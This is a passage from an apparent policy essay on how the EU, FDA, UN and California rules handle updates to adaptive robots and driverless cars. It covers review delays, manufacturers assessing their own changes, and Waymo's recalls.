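| EU Machinery Regulation | Did an unplanned change add a risk that needs new protection? | Whoever makes the change | The robot must stay within its defined task and movement space |
| FDA change control plan | Did the FDA accept this kind of change and its tests beforehand? | The maker proposes and the FDA reviews | The plan would have to define limits and tests for the adaptation |

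The Machinery Regulation deals with adaptation most directly, by limiting how the robot's behaviour may change. This can work for a controller with one adjustable gain. The manufacturer limits the gain, tests the permitted range and asks the assessor to accept that range instead of a single value. Even then, the range may be safe only under some conditions, as the cold oil example showed.

No one can test a learned policy with millions of weights at the ends of its range. An arm can stay inside its permitted movement space and still hand someone a knife blade-first. To meet the requirement to prevent hazardous changes, the designer must be able to recognise them, which is the main difficulty. Yu raises the same problem when he asks how to decide that a machine has changed "enough" to need a new assessment.

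The Regulation requires self-evolving machines to keep data for one year on how their software-based safety systems make decisions. These logs help investigators only partly, because the gain of an ordinary motion controller might not count as such data. A log could therefore meet the requirement but omit the number needed to explain an accident.

An adaptive robot could instead save what it learns as a proposed update and use it only after testing. This turns adaptation into a series of releases, which the existing rules can cover. This approach would not suit a damaged aircraft or a robot that must adjust to a heavy load while lifting it.

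### Delay and self-assessment

Makers complain that requiring renewed approval keeps dangerous software in use. In the earlier fleet of 2,000 robots, a fault that occurs once per 1,000 robot-hours would occur about 840 more times if a regulator took six weeks to review the repair. Covington, a law firm that advises such companies, warns in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) that makers may have to allow for regulatory lead time when they change their operations or technology. California's DMV has 30 business days to tell an applicant whether an application is complete and another 30 to ask for corrections.

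The complaint is weaker for changes that only repair a fault. A US recall requires notice but not permission. California's list does not include repairs, and in the EU an unplanned repair that adds no risk does not count as a substantial modification of a machine. Operators can also slow robots down or withdraw them during a review, although this is expensive and a hospital may depend on the robot.

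The complaint is stronger where an update affects a vehicle's type approval. It may also apply to change control plans, because an urgent repair usually responds to a fault that nobody foresaw, so the plan may not list it. A regulator could reduce the problem by accepting some kinds of emergency repair in advance, such as those that only lower speeds or add stops. These repairs would still need tests, because sudden braking can cause a crash.

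Critics make the opposite complaint, that makers judge their own changes. Under UN Regulation 156, the maker first decides whether an update affects the vehicle's approval. Most machinery manufacturers assess their own products. For nearly a decade, NHTSA has invited makers of driverless cars to submit voluntary safety assessments, but it does not approve or comment on them. Covington says makers have tended to submit general descriptions.

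Waymo's recalls support this criticism, because the company judged its own school-bus and freeway repairs, and dangerous behaviour recurred after both. An outside reviewer might not have found the remaining faults, but could have asked for the test results that Waymo has not published.

Makers can argue that they have the data, the simulators and the engineers who know the software, and that no agency could retest every release. A reasonable division of responsibility would let makers restrict or repair their robots quickly but require outside review before they expand what the robots may do. California's rules come closest to this. The DMV evaluates the maker's safety case, can consult outside experts, and decides when a restriction ends.

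The rules still do not specify how much evidence is enough. The DMV may grant a permit only if testing satisfies it that the car poses no "unreasonable risk", which Covington notes the rules do not define. The 25,000 test miles required for an amended permit do little to reveal rare faults, since even a road trial four times as long would probably have missed Waymo's school-bus defect.
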